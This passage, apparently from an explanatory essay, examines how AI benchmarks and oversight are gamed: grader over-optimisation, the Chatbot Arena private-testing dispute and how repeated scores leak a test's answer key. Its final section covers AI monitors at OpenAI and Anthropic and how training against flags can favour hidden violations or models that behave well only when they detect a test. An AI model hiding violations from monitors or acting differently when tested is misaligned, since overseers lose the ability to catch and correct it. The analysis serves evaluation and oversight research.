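Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model originally produced, and *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the grader. Quality peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger graders with more training data allowed more optimisation before quality fell. The experiment used a large model's score as its measure of true quality, which made it possible to run the comparison thousands of times but could not account for any errors that model made.

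In a more recent experiment, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) optimised a model for a particular test instead of a particular grader. They trained versions of the model on the same amount of data but varied how much of it came from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where anyone can enter a question, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They then tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of questions from the same source that an AI judge grades. The model won 23.5% of the time with no leaderboard data and 49.9% with 70% leaderboard data. Its performance on other tasks improved little.

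Some of that gain may be real, since a model that has seen the questions people ask may answer them better. But the limited gains elsewhere suggest that much of it was specific to this kind of test. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on the leaderboard itself. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two. However, a correlation across ordinary models doesn't guarantee that a model trained on this data would rank similarly on both, for the same reason that the grader's accuracy on ordinary answers didn't help in the example above.

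### Private tests on a public leaderboard

A developer can also raise its score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased models from Meta on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 unreleased models on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, and no university laboratory had any.

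Every leaderboard score contains some luck, because it depends on which questions people happened to ask and how they voted. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. Because of this noise, a developer that publishes the best of several scores will, on average, publish one that is too high.

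The size of this advantage depends on the number of votes behind each score. The two identical models had margins of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 if these are the usual 95% margins. Arena calculates that 50 tests with 3,000 votes would inflate the best score by about 11 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 5. The table applies both standard deviations to equally good versions.

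| Versions tested | Inflation of the best score, standard deviation 11 | Inflation, standard deviation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 11 points |

With the noisier scores, a second test adds 6 points and an eleventh only half a point. If tests cost the developer almost nothing, even half a point is worth having, just as a job seeker with an automatic application tool keeps applying even when the odds are very low. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much larger figures from a simulation, but they are hard to rely on. It puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objects that the simulated spread of scores was an arbitrary choice.

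Real versions of a model also differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing among them is genuine. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. Suppose 27 versions differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 11 points, the best score will be about 30 points above the average version's true quality, and 16 of those points will be luck. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score will be 22 points above that average, and only 4 or 5 of those points will be luck. More votes reduce the noise, which helps the developer choose a better model and makes the published score more accurate.

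Arena argues that the effect of luck fades as new votes arrive. If the chosen model gained 11 points from luck in its first 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes would cut that gain to about 5.5 points, and 27,000 would cut it to about 1. The inflation therefore matters most just after a release, when a new model attracts the most attention.

Singh and colleagues proposed that the leaderboard publish every score and limit each developer to, for example, three unreleased versions at a time. Arena did not adopt the first proposal. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, developers can still test several unreleased versions and see the results privately. When a developer releases one of these models, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The label warns readers that the score may partly reflect luck, but the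 developer still keeps whatever it learned from the other versions.

The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena says that it published the rules in March 2024 and that any developer can test as many versions as it has capacity for. Even if private testing is open to every developer, it can still mainly help companies that have 27 versions to test. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena depends on people trusting its rankings.

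### How repeated scores give away a test

Developers can learn something about a test's secret answers each time they see a score. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and a developer can see only the total score. It submits "yes" to everything, then changes the first answer to "no" and submits again. If the score goes up by one, the right answer is "no", and if it goes down, the right answer is "yes". By repeating this for each question, the developer gets the complete answer key after 101 submissions, and a model that copies it will score 100% without being able to answer any new question.

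Noise slows this down but doesn't stop it. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 5 points, a single attempt can't reliably reveal a one-point change. The developer can repeat each submission 100 times and average the scores, which reduces the noise to half a point and identifies about 98% of the answers correctly. This takes about 10,000 submissions, which would cost $100,000 at $10 each or $100 at one cent each.

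An expensive evaluation is therefore harder to game in this way, even if nobody intended the cost as a protection. If the evaluation is cheap, the evaluator needs another limit, such as capping the number of attempts, replacing the questions regularly, or revealing less each time. A score out of 100 carries at most 6.7 bits of information, while a pass or fail carries at most one. To learn 100 independent yes-or-no answers, a developer would need at least about 15 exact scores or 100 pass-or-fail results, and usually many more.

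Developers rarely set out to extract a test's answer key, but ordinary development can have a similar effect. When a team tries changes and keeps those that raise the score, it also learns about the test. Some of what it learns will be useful for other tasks, but some will apply only to the test's own questions.

Chatbot Arena has no fixed answer key, because people bring new questions every day, but frequent testing can still reveal what its users ask and which answers they like. When Singh and colleagues raised the number of versions they entered from one to three, the share of the leaderboard's questions they could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Under its 2026 policy, Arena shares conversations from private tests with developers to help them improve their models.

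### AI overseers in use

OpenAI and Anthropic now use AI overseers to monitor their own systems. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring. The first consists of probes, small detectors that look for signs of trouble in a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer and an AI agent that investigates suspicious cases come next, followed by further automated investigation and a response by people. For models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now monitors every run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, so it no longer has to choose at random which runs to check.

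OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring as one of several safeguards, alongside training models to behave well, running them in isolated environments and blocking dangerous actions. Blocking doesn't depend on deterrence, because it prevents the harm whether or not the model's behaviour changes afterwards.

Anthropic also runs monitors that translate a model's internal activity into text. Its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has turned towards safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

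Part of the reason for this work is that an older method of oversight, reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, may be getting weaker. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and Lindsey notes that OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than an earlier model's. In the inspection game, such a weakening would be a fall in *λ*, the share of violations that a check catches. If checks already cover everything, making them even cheaper can't compensate for the fall.

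The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is similarly cautious. It says that many monitoring techniques are new, that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

A developer that catches a violation also has to decide whether to use it in training. Under the inspection game, the developer should penalise it, but penalising what an overseer catches favours behaviour that the overseer misses. For example, if an overseer catches 90% of open violations and 10% of hidden ones, training the system to avoid whatever is flagged makes an open violation nine times as likely to be penalised as a hidden one. Part of OpenAI's account covers monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to hide.

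| | Open violations | Hidden violations | All violations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 20 | 120 | 92 |
| After training | 0 | 60 | 60 | 6 |

The training has halved violations, but the number of flags has fallen by 93%, partly because the overseer now catches only 10% of violations, down from 77%. A developer who relied on the number of flags would think the problem was nearly solved.

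A second overseer that plays no part in training can better estimate how many violations remain, if it doesn't miss the same ones as the first. But if the developer trains 27 versions of a model and releases the one that the second overseer flags least, it is selecting partly for good behaviour, partly for luck and partly for violations that this overseer misses.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It also discusses whether models can tell when they are being tested. If a model behaved well only when it detected a test, the results of a fixed test would be misleading even if the questions had never leaked.

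Outsiders must currently rely largely on developers' own accounts. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing regular figures on how well the company oversees its AI agents, and includes a first set. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. These evaluators could compare what the overseers flag with their own findings, much as Olken's engineers compared the villages' accounts with the roads.
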